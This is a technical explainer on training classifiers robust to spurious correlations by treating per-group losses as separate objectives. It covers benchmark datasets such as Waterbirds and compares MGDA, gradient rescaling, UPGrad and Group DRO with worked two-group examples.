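# Multi-objective optimisation of per-group losses for robustness to spurious correlations

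## Spurious correlations and the losses of separate groups

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data without determining it. Classifiers usually learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the mean loss over all training examples. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The classifier can learn any pattern that lowers the mean loss, including a spurious one, and it then fails on examples where the pattern does not hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes neural networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of features of the disease.

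Examples that break a spurious correlation are often few, so they have little effect on the mean loss. One remedy is to split the data into groups, compute a loss for each group, and treat each loss as a separate objective, using multi-objective optimisation to lower them together.

### Waterbirds

Much of the work on this problem uses Waterbirds, a dataset of composite photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of an existing collection of species photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have ocean or lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have forest. The background is the spurious attribute, and class and background together give four groups, whose training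 sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Some papers label these counts differently. Kirichenko and colleagues swap landbirds with waterbirds and land with water, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, so the 3,498 images appear as waterbirds on water.

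Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, with 240 training images between them. A classifier that used only the background would get all 240 wrong but still be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Learning to recognise birds could therefore raise training accuracy by at most five percentage points.

Networks trained on average loss learn to use the background first. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large general photo collection. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average but 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

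The network eventually fits the minority images but generalises poorly to new ones. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this by how much a large network has to memorise. A network that relies on the background need only memorise the few images where the background misleads, while one that relies on the bird must memorise every image where the bird is hard to identify, and there may be many more of those. They hypothesise that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation, and prove a version of this for a simplified linear model.

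A network that relies too much on the background can still learn to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds and measured 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. Even a network trained without minority images, which scored 38.4% on the worst group, reached 94% on grey backgrounds. Both networks had learned features of the bird as well as the background, but the final layer put too much weight on the background.

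### Group losses and how to score them

Write $y$ for the label and $a$ for the spurious attribute. A group $g$ is usually one combination $(y, a)$, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the loss of group $g$ is the mean loss over its own examples, $\ell_g(\theta)$, and the $K$ groups together give a vector of losses:

$$L(\theta) = (\ell_1(\theta), \ldots, \ell_K(\theta)).$$

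Training needs to know which group each example belongs to. The finished classifier does not see group labels at test time.

If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples and mean loss $\ell_g(\theta)$, the average loss over all examples is $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,\ell_g(\theta)$ (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021, *Focus on the Common Good*). Average-loss training therefore already combines the group losses, with weights set by each group's share of the training data rather than chosen deliberately. On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land get a weight of 0.012. Reweighting uses other fixed weights, while group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest group loss.

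Three scores are in common use. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy of any group. Average accuracy weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data. The unweighted mean gives each group's test accuracy equal weight. The background-only classifier would score 0% on worst-group accuracy, 95.0% on average accuracy and 50% on the unweighted mean.

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would get 50% raw test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues instead compute accuracy for each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set. The 97.3% average accuracy for average-loss training is weighted this way.

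Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, add the unweighted mean of the group accuracies to the usual two scores because large groups dominate the weighted average. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use the unweighted mean as their main score. It can still hide a failure on one group. For example, three groups at 95% and one at 55% average 85%. Worst-group accuracy would show the 55%, but it is noisy because it is computed from few test examples. For one model trained to minimise average loss on the CelebA dataset, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.2 for average accuracy.

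### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Combined with the three labels, this makes six groups. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first.

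CivilComments consists of comments from online forums, which the classifier must label as toxic or not. Eight attributes each record whether a comment mentions a particular identity, such as female, Black or Muslim. Idrissi and colleagues also describe a coarser version with a single attribute, which records whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

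Average-loss training leaves a gap on all of these, but its size varies widely between studies. The table compares Sagawa and colleagues' networks, trained with standard settings until they fitted the training data, with Idrissi and colleagues' tuned networks.

| Dataset | Average accuracy (Sagawa and colleagues) | Worst group (Sagawa and colleagues) | Worst group, tuned (Idrissi and colleagues) |
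|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| CivilComments | – | – | 61.3% |

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This selection needs group labels, although the training ignores them. Access to those labels cannot fully explain why their baseline did better than that of Sagawa and colleagues, who also searched with group-labelled validation data and got only 63.7% on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues tried fewer settings, which probably explains part of the difference. A new method that reaches 86% on Waterbirds looks like a large improvement over the weaker baseline but little improvement over the stronger one.

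The four datasets also may not all test the same thing. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation, but MultiNLI and CivilComments as cases of imbalance, meaning that some attributes or classes are rare. This seems fair for MultiNLI. Negation words correlate with contradiction (76.1% of pairs that have one are contradictions, against 30.0% of the others), but only about 7% of pairs have one, so the shortcut is of limited use to a classifier.

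### Pareto optimality and stationarity

With one loss per group there is usually no single best model, since the parameters that suit one group best need not suit another. Multi-objective optimisation replaces "best" with a weaker notion. Parameters $\theta$ *dominate* $\theta'$ if they are at least as good for every group and better for at least one:

$$\ell_g(\theta) \le \ell_g(\theta') \text{ for every } g, \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_h(\theta) < \ell_h(\theta') \text{ for some } h.$$

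Parameters are *Pareto optimal* if no others dominate them, so that no group's loss can decrease without another's increasing. The loss vectors of all Pareto-optimal parameters form the Pareto front.

Suppose three models have majority and minority losses of (0.2, 1.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). The model at (0.3, 0.6) dominates the one at (0.3, 0.9). Neither of the models at (0.2, 1.5) and (0.3, 0.6) dominates the other, although most people worried about the minority would readily pick (0.3, 0.6). Pareto optimality is therefore a weak requirement. Even a model that exactly minimises the average loss is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower average. A method that reaches the Pareto front can still have poor worst-group accuracy, depending on where on the front it ends up.

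Checking optimality directly would mean comparing a model with every other possible model. Algorithms check a local condition on the gradients instead. The gradient $\nabla\ell_g(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space in which group $g$'s loss rises fastest. Group weights are numbers $w_1, \ldots, w_K$, none negative, that sum to one. Parameters are *Pareto stationary* if some choice of group weights makes the gradients cancel:

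$$\sum_g w_g \nabla\ell_g(\theta) = 0.$$

If no such weights exist, there is a common descent direction, meaning a direction $d$ with $\nabla\ell_g(\theta)\cdot d < 0$ for every $g$. A small enough step along $d$ lowers every group's loss. If such weights do exist, there is no common descent direction, because the weighted sum of the rates $\nabla\ell_g(\theta)\cdot d$ is zero for every $d$, whereas it would be negative if every rate were negative.

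Stationarity is necessary for optimality when the losses are differentiable and the parameters are unconstrained, because at a point that is not stationary, a small step along a common descent direction gives a model that dominates the current one.

Pareto stationarity does not guarantee Pareto optimality, because gradients describe the losses only locally and to first order. With a single group, stationarity just means a zero gradient, which also occurs at saddle points and poor local minima. With several groups, a point is also stationary whenever one group's gradient is zero, however high the other groups' losses are. For example, take two parameters $u$ and $v$, with $\ell_1 = u^2$ and $\ell_2 = (v-1)^2$, at the point $(0, 0)$. The first group's gradient is zero there, so putting all the weight on that group satisfies the condition. But moving to $(0, 1)$ cuts the second group's loss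 from 1 to 0 and leaves the first group's at 0. A network that fits a large group almost perfectly is close to being stationary in this way.

If every group loss is convex and the weights that cancel the gradients are all positive, a Pareto stationary point minimises a weighted sum of the losses and is therefore Pareto optimal. Neural network losses are not convex, so the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a standard method for finding common descent directions, can guarantee only stationarity for them. Phan and colleagues' claim that MGDA guarantees solutions on the Pareto front is therefore too strong for neural networks.

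Two groups $g$ and $h$ *conflict* when their loss gradients have a negative inner product, $\nabla\ell_g \cdot \nabla\ell_h < 0$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on group $g$'s loss then changes group $h$'s loss by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_g\cdot\nabla\ell_h$, which is positive, so the step that lowers $g$'s loss raises $h$'s.

### A two-group example

A case with two parameters and two groups makes the arithmetic visible. The parameters are the weight a classifier puts on the core feature (the bird, in Waterbirds) and the weight it puts on the spurious feature (the background), in that order. At the current point in training:

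| Group | Share of data | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.2 | (−1, −2) |
| Minority | 5% | 1.5 | (−1, 1) |

More weight on the core feature lowers both groups' losses at a rate of 1. More weight on the spurious feature lowers the majority's loss at a rate of 2 but raises the minority's at a rate of 1. The inner product of the two groups' gradients is $(-1)(-1) + (-2)(1) = -1$, so their gradients conflict.

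Average-loss training weights the gradients by the groups' shares:

$$0.95\,(-1, -2) + 0.05\,(-1, 1) = (-1, -1.85).$$

It steps the opposite way, along $(1, 1.85)$, which adds nearly twice as much weight to the background as to the bird. To first order, the majority's loss changes at a rate of $-1 - 3.7 = -4.7$ and the minority's at $-1 + 1.85 = 0.85$. With a step size of 0.01, the majority's loss falls from 0.2 to 0.153, while the minority's rises from 1.5 to about 1.509. The average loss falls from 0.265 to 0.221, so the average alone does not reveal that the minority's loss has risen.

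The imbalance in group sizes causes this. If the majority's share of the data is $p$, the average-loss step is $(1, 3p - 1)$ and the minority's loss changes at a rate of $3p - 2$, so it rises whenever the majority holds more than two thirds.

The harm to the minority is also avoidable at this point. Every combination of the two gradients with weights that sum to one has −1 as its first entry, so the gradients cannot cancel. The point is therefore not Pareto stationary, and a common descent direction must exist. The simplest is $(1, 0)$, which leaves the background weight unchanged and lowers both losses at a rate of 1.

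## Finding one update that lowers every group's loss

A common descent direction is easy to find by eye in the two-group example, which has only two parameters. A neural network has millions, so training needs a procedure that finds a common descent direction from the group gradients or determines that none exists. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) does this at every training step.

### The shortest combination of the gradients

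When the parameters move along a direction $d$, group $g$'s loss changes at the rate $\nabla\ell_g\cdot d$. If the rate is negative, its size is the group's gain. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, proposed the direction that makes the largest of these rates as low as possible, with a penalty on the length of $d$:

$$\min_d \; \max_g \; \nabla\ell_g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

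Without the penalty there would be no minimum, since doubling any direction that helps every group would double all the gains. The maximum is taken over rates of change, not losses, so a group with a high loss gets no priority. The method doesn't require ranking the objectives or choosing weights in advance, and with a single objective it reduces to ordinary steepest descent. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) trace the idea further back, to a 1980 paper by Mukai.

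This problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters. An equivalent problem, its dual, has only one unknown per group. The largest of several numbers equals their largest possible weighted average, so the maximum over groups can become a maximum over group weights:

$$\min_d \; \max_w \; \Big(\sum_g w_g\nabla\ell_g\Big)\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

The expression is convex in $d$ and linear in $w$, and the set of possible weights is closed and bounded. Under these conditions the minimum and maximum can change places without changing the value. For fixed weights, setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $d = -\sum_g w_g\nabla\ell_g$, and the expression then equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\sum_g w_g\nabla\ell_g\|^2$. Maximising this over the weights means making the combined gradient as short as possible:

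$$\min_w \; \Big\|\sum_g w_g\nabla\ell_g\Big\|^2.$$

The combined gradients for all possible weights make up the convex hull of the group gradients. For two groups the hull is the line segment between the tips of the two gradients, and for three it is usually a triangle. MGDA steps along $-m$, where $m$ is the point of the hull closest to the origin. Huang and Chen (2026) point out in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* that $m$ is unique, although several sets of weights may produce it.

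Jean-Antoine Désidéri defined the method by the shortest vector and named it MGDA. He was interested in engineering design, where each discipline has its own criterion. The abstract of his 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a cooperative phase in which all the criteria improve, followed if necessary by a competitive phase in which they can no longer all improve. In *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012), he proved that the procedure converges to a Pareto stationary point.

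### Why every group gains

The proof needs only the fact that $m$ is the shortest vector in the hull. Take any group $h$. The hull contains the whole segment from $m$ to $\nabla\ell_h$, and no point on that segment is shorter than $m$. For every $t$ between 0 and 1, therefore,

$$\|m + t(\nabla\ell_h - m)\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + 2t\,m\cdot(\nabla\ell_h - m) + t^2\|\nabla\ell_h - m\|^2 \ge \|m\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\|m\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves

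$$m\cdot\nabla\ell_h \ge \|m\|^2.$$

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) cite this inequality as Wolfe's criterion in *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*. Conversely, any point of the hull that satisfies the inequality for every group must be the one closest to the origin.

If $m$ is not zero, a step along $-m$ lowers every group's loss at a rate of at least $\|m\|^2$. If $m$ is zero, the point is Pareto stationary.

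Groups with positive weight all gain the same amount, $\|m\|^2$. The weighted average of the gains is $\sum_h w_h\,(m\cdot\nabla\ell_h) = m\cdot m = \|m\|^2$, and no group gains less than $\|m\|^2$, so a positively weighted group that gained more would raise the average above $\|m\|^2$. Groups with zero weight gain at least as much.

For two groups, the shortest vector has a closed form. The weight on the first group is

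$$w_1 = \frac{(\nabla\ell_2 - \nabla\ell_1)\cdot\nabla\ell_2}{\|\nabla\ell_1 - \nabla\ell_2\|^2},$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range, and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$. The cut-off applies when the gradients point in similar directions and one is much shorter, in which case the shorter gradient gets all the weight. It never applies to two groups in conflict.

In the two-group example the majority's gradient is $(-1, -2)$ and the minority's is $(-1, 1)$. Their difference is $(0, 3)$, so the majority's weight is $3/9 = 1/3$ and the minority's is $2/3$. The combined gradient is

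$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, -2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1, 1) = (-1, 0).$$

MGDA therefore steps along $(1, 0)$, the direction found by eye, which lowers both groups' losses at a rate of 1 per unit of step size. With a step size of 0.01, the majority's loss falls from 0.2 to 0.19 and the minority's from 1.5 to 1.49, whereas the average-loss step raised the minority's loss. But the average loss falls more slowly, to 0.255 instead of 0.221 with that step.

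If we add a third group with gradient $(-2, 0)$, the shortest vector is still $(-1, 0)$. The new group's loss falls at rate 2 under the resulting update, but the group gets zero weight because MGDA gives weight only to the groups whose losses fall most slowly.

Because the gains are equal, MGDA also does little to close the gap between the losses of two conflicting groups. In the example, the losses are 1.3 apart both before and after the step. The gap stays the same as long as both groups keep positive weight and the steps are small.

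All these rates hold only for small steps. If no group's gradient changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved, a step of size $\eta$ lowers every loss by at least $\eta(1 - \eta L/2)\|m\|^2$, so any step size below $2/L$ is safe. Nobody knows $L$ for a real network, but Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, analyse a version of the method that doesn't need it. This version tries a step size of 1 and halves it until every loss has fallen by a sufficient amount. They prove that the length of the shortest $m$ found in the first $k$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for ordinary gradient descent on one loss. Neural network training usually follows a preset learning rate with no such check, so a step can raise a group's loss even if $m$ is exact.

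### Many groups and large networks

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought MGDA to deep networks. Their aim was to train one network on several tasks, with a separate loss for each. Existing algorithms for the shortest vector in a hull assumed many points in two or three dimensions. A network has the reverse, a few gradients with millions of entries each, so Sener and Koltun used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for minimising a convex function over a region such as the set of group weights. Applied to groups, it runs as follows:

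1. Compute the inner product of every pair of group gradients and store the results in a $K \times K$ matrix. The later steps need only this matrix.
2. Start with equal weights, $1/K$ each.
3. Find the group whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current combined gradient. This group would gain least from the current step.
4. Use the two-group formula to find the shortest vector on the segment between the combined gradient and that group's gradient, and shift weight to the group accordingly.
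5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the shift is close to zero or the algorithm reaches an iteration limit.

In the two-group example, equal weights give a combined gradient of $(-1, -0.5)$. Its inner product is 2 with the majority's gradient and 0.5 with the minority's, so the minority's loss would fall less. The shortest vector on the segment from $(-1, -0.5)$ to the minority's gradient, $(-1, 1)$, is $(-1, 0)$, a third of the way along. The update therefore scales both weights by $2/3$ and adds $1/3$ to the minority's, which changes $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(1/3, 2/3)$. These weights give the shortest possible combined gradient after one round, but with more groups it usually takes several.

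Computing the gradients is the slow part. Each task needs its own backward pass through the network (the calculation that produces a gradient), so 40 tasks need 40 passes over the same images. Sener and Koltun proposed MGDA-UB, which chooses the weights using gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the examples instead of its parameters, because a single pass produces all of these gradients. They tested it on CelebA, treating 40 attributes of each portrait as separate tasks. Training time fell from 429.9 hours with full MGDA to 16.1 hours with MGDA-UB. The average error was 8.25%, compared with 8.33% for full MGDA and 9.62% for an equally weighted sum of the losses.

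The shortcut does not carry over well to groups. Every image in the 40-task experiment counts towards all the tasks, but an example usually belongs to only one group. A group's loss then depends only on the representations of its own examples, so the representation gradients of two groups share no non-zero entries and their inner product is always zero. The calculation therefore leaves out any conflict between groups, and the groups' weights depend only on the lengths of their gradients.

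Suppose each group in the two-group example has one training example, which the network represents by a single number, and the representation gradients have length 0.5 for the majority and 1 for the minority. MGDA-UB then gives the majority a weight of 0.8, and the resulting step, $(1, 1.4)$, raises the minority's loss at a rate of 0.4. Sener and Koltun state a theorem that if the matrix of derivatives linking representations to parameters has full rank, MGDA-UB either finds a common descent direction or has reached a Pareto stationary point. That matrix can have full rank here, so this case is a counterexample. The shortest combination of representation gradients need not correspond to the shortest combination of parameter gradients.

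A shortcut is less necessary when the objectives are group losses. Each group's backward pass covers only that group's examples, so the passes for all the groups together cover each example once. Full MGDA therefore takes little more computation than average-loss training, although it must hold $K$ gradients in memory.

### When one group is nearly fitted

MGDA's weights depend on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. The hull contains every group gradient, so $m$ cannot be longer than the shortest of them. Every group with positive weight gains exactly $\|m\|^2$, so its gain cannot exceed the squared length of the shortest gradient.

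In classification, the groups that the network already predicts well tend to have the smallest gradients. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to the network's output shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches one. On a dataset like Waterbirds, this happens first for the majority groups.

Suppose that the majority in the two-group example is nearly fitted. Its loss has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02 and its gradient has shrunk tenfold, to $(-0.1, -0.2)$, while the minority still has a loss of 1.5 and a gradient of $(-1, 1)$. The formula gives

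$$w_1 = \frac{(-0.9, 1.2)\cdot(-1, 1)}{0.9^2 + 1.2^2} = \frac{2.1}{2.25} \approx 0.93.$$

The majority's weight has risen from 0.33 to 0.93, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from that group. The combined gradient is $(-0.16, -0.12)$, and each group's gain is $0.16^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.04$, down from 1. The direction is also worse, because the step $(0.16, 0.12)$ adds three quarters as much weight to the background as to the bird, whereas the earlier step added none to the background.

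Weighting the groups equally would give the step $(0.55, -0.4)$, which reduces the model's weight on the background. The minority's loss would fall at a rate of 0.95, while the majority's loss, currently 0.02, would rise at a rate of 0.025. Most people who cared about the minority would accept that trade, but MGDA rules out any step that raises a group's loss to first order.

If a group's gradient reaches zero, the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops, whatever the other losses are. With cross-entropy, the gradient usually only approaches zero, so training slows down instead of stopping, but the result can be much the same. Suppose the losses are again $\ell_1 = u^2$ and $\ell_2 = (v-1)^2$, and training starts at $u = 0.2$, $v = 0$, where they are 0.04 and 1. The two gradients are perpendicular, so both groups keep positive weight and their losses fall by equal amounts. Once the first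 loss has fallen by 0.04, it is at its minimum of 0, and the second is left at 0.96, although it could also reach 0.

The end point in this example is only *weakly* Pareto optimal, which means that no other parameters lower both groups' losses, but some lower one group's loss without raising the other's. According to Hu and colleagues, every Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal if every loss is strictly convex, but neither loss here is strictly convex in both parameters. Ta (2024) describes convergence to points that are only weakly Pareto optimal as a problem that work outside multi-agent reinforcement learning often overlooks. Ta proposes a modified algorithm, MGDA++, and proves that it reaches Pareto-optimal points for two smooth, convex objectives.

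Lowering every loss at each step also does not guarantee better test accuracy than using fixed weights. Huang and Chen compared MGDA with fixed weights on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. On art, the hardest style for both methods, MGDA with exact gradients reached 59.0% test accuracy and fixed weights reached 64.9%, though the fixed-weight results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 3.8 points). MGDA was also about three points lower on clip art and less than one point higher on the other two styles. The comparison does not show whether short gradients caused MGDA's lower accuracy.

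### Rescaling the gradients

A common response is to rescale the gradients before looking for the shortest vector. Grover, Vasiloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision*, scale each gradient to length one for this reason. They use the resulting weights to measure which objectives conflict, and train on one objective at a time. LibMTL, a software library for multi-task learning, can divide each gradient by its length, by the current loss, or by the product of the two, but does no rescaling by default.

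The table applies each option to the two-group example with the majority nearly fitted.

| Divide each gradient by | Step | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Its length | (0.58, 0.09) | 0.076 | 0.48 |
| The group's loss | (0.80, −0.33) | 0.015 | 1.13 |
| Both | (0.57, −0.27) | 0.002 | 0.84 |

Every option gives the minority a much larger gain. Part of the improvement comes from a longer step, which a higher learning rate could also provide, but most comes from the step's direction. Dividing by gradient length raises the minority's gain per unit of step length from 0.20 to 0.83.

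Every option still lowers both groups' losses, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change which directions lower that group's loss. But this is guaranteed only if the step combines the rescaled gradients. For example, dividing by length gives each of the two groups a weight of one half, and applying those weights to the original gradients produces the step $(0.55, -0.4)$, which raises the majority's loss.

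After rescaling, the groups no longer gain equally. When each gradient has length one, a group's gain is proportional to the length of its original gradient. At the example's starting point, before the majority is nearly fitted, the majority gains 0.76 and the minority 0.48, so the gap between them widens. Dividing by the loss is the same as running MGDA on the logarithms of the losses, so the groups with positive weight improve by equal percentages. That suits a minority with a high loss better. It preserves the ratio of the losses instead of the difference, and at the nearly fitted point the minority's loss is 75 times the majority's.

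Dividing by length also removes information about how close a group is to its minimum. A gradient that is almost zero counts as much as a large one, and rescaling it also magnifies any error in it, which matters when gradients are estimated from small batches. Ordinary gradients shrink near a group's minimum, so the steps get smaller. Rescaled gradients keep their full length, so the parameters jump back and forth across the minimum unless the learning rate falls. If the gradient is exactly zero, the division is undefined.

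No theory determines which scale is right. Désidéri faced this problem in a second version of MGDA, which rescales the gradients before combining them. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, call the choice of scaling factors "very important but arbitrary" and note that the resulting direction generally differs from that of the original method.

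*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) introduces UPGrad, which avoids conflict without looking for the shortest vector. UPGrad replaces each group's gradient with the nearest vector that has no negative inner product with any group's gradient, then averages the results. Hu and colleagues prove that directions built this way approach Pareto stationarity at the same $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate. In the two-group example, UPGrad steps along $(1.35, 0.45)$, and the minority gains 0.9. When the majority's gradient shrinks tenfold, the step becomes $(0.675, -0.225)$ and the minority still gains 0.9. UPGrad continues to lower the minority's loss even if the majority's gradient reaches zero. But while that gradient is nonzero, however short, UPGrad, like MGDA, never takes a step that raises the majority's loss to first order.

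## How this differs from minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), unlike MGDA and UPGrad, can raise the loss of a group that is already doing well, because its objective is the largest group loss alone:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \ell_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues arrive at this objective by requiring a low loss on every dataset that mixes the training groups in some proportion. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst group by itself. The objective is therefore the same as

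$$\min_\theta \; \max_w \; \sum_g w_g\,\ell_g(\theta).$$

A low worst-group loss protects a model against any change in the groups' proportions between training and use, but not against changes within a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that such changes are likely when a minority group has few training examples.

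Earlier work had minimised the worst group's loss for shifts in label proportions and for data from several sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied this objective to spurious correlations in large neural networks and gave an algorithm for training these networks.

### Updating the group weights

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually during training. Each update works as follows:

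1. Compute the loss on an example from some group $g$ (in practice, on a small batch).
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

If every group's loss enters each update and the weights start equal, group DRO gives each group a weight proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of its past losses. Pee and Royset (2011), in *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, analyse a closely related method that replaces the maximum with the smooth function $\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_g \exp(p\,\ell_g)$. Its gradient is also a weighted sum of the group gradients, but the weights are proportional to $\exp(p\,\ell_g)$ and so depend only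 on the current losses. Group DRO's weights become more extreme the longer one group stays the worst, and they take time to adjust when another group becomes the worst.

In the two-group example, suppose the weights start equal, $\eta_q = 0.1$, and, for simplicity, the losses stay at 0.2 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority. Each update then multiplies the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's by $e^{0.13}$, about 1.14. The minority's weight reaches 0.79 after ten updates and 0.93 after twenty. With a minority weight of $w$, the parameters move along $(1, 2 - 3w)$, which lowers both losses as long as $w$ is between $1/3$ and $5/6$. The weight passes $5/6$ at the thirteenth update, and from then on the majority's loss rises.

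In the limit, all the weight is on the minority and the step is $(1, -1)$. The minority's loss falls at a rate of 2 and the majority's rises at a rate of 1. With a step size of 0.01, the minority's loss falls from 1.5 to 1.48, the majority's rises from 0.2 to 0.21, and the average loss rises from 0.265 to 0.274.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ updates gives an expected worst-group loss that exceeds the optimum by at most a margin shrinking as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, because the algorithm doesn't need a separate gradient for every group at each step.

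Neural network losses are not convex, but newer theory covers some non-convex problems. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, give an algorithm for a broad class of problems that includes Group DRO with smooth losses, because the objective is linear in the group weights. The number of gradient evaluations it needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point grows as $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^4$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The guarantee is for a different algorithm from the one in common use, and a stationary point need not have the lowest possible worst-group loss.

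### The original results

Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with average-loss training and with upweighting, which samples every group equally often. They tuned the strength of the penalty on large parameters and the stopping point. For Group DRO, they also tuned an adjustment for group size. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
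|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The gains over average-loss training were large, but average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. The advantage over equal sampling is less certain. On Waterbirds and CelebA it is 3.4 and 5.6 points, no more than about twice the standard deviation of the difference. It is clear only on MultiNLI, because equal sampling did worse than average-loss training there. The first column also looks too low for Waterbirds and CelebA, given Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned average-loss baselines.

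Group DRO needed early stopping or a strong penalty to get these results. With standard settings it reached 41.1% on CelebA, the same as average-loss training, because both networks had fitted nearly every training example, leaving almost no worst-group training loss to reduce.

Jo and colleagues call Group DRO a foundational approach. They list five later methods that first infer the groups and then train with an established robust method, often Group DRO.

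### The largest loss and the smallest improvement

Group DRO sets the group weights from the losses, so it prioritises the group with the largest loss. MGDA uses the gradients instead, and so prioritises the group whose loss would improve least.

The two methods differ most when the majority is nearly fitted. In that version of the example, MGDA gives the majority a weight of 0.93, while group DRO ends up putting all the weight on the minority. Group DRO's step, $(1, -1)$, lowers the minority's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the majority's at a rate of only 0.1.

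But Group DRO doesn't account for how much a step raises the other groups' losses. If the minority's gradient in the original example were smaller, at $(-0.1, 0.1)$, training on the minority alone would lower its loss at a rate of 0.02 and raise the majority's at a rate of 0.1, five times as fast. A step along $(1, 0)$ would lower both losses.

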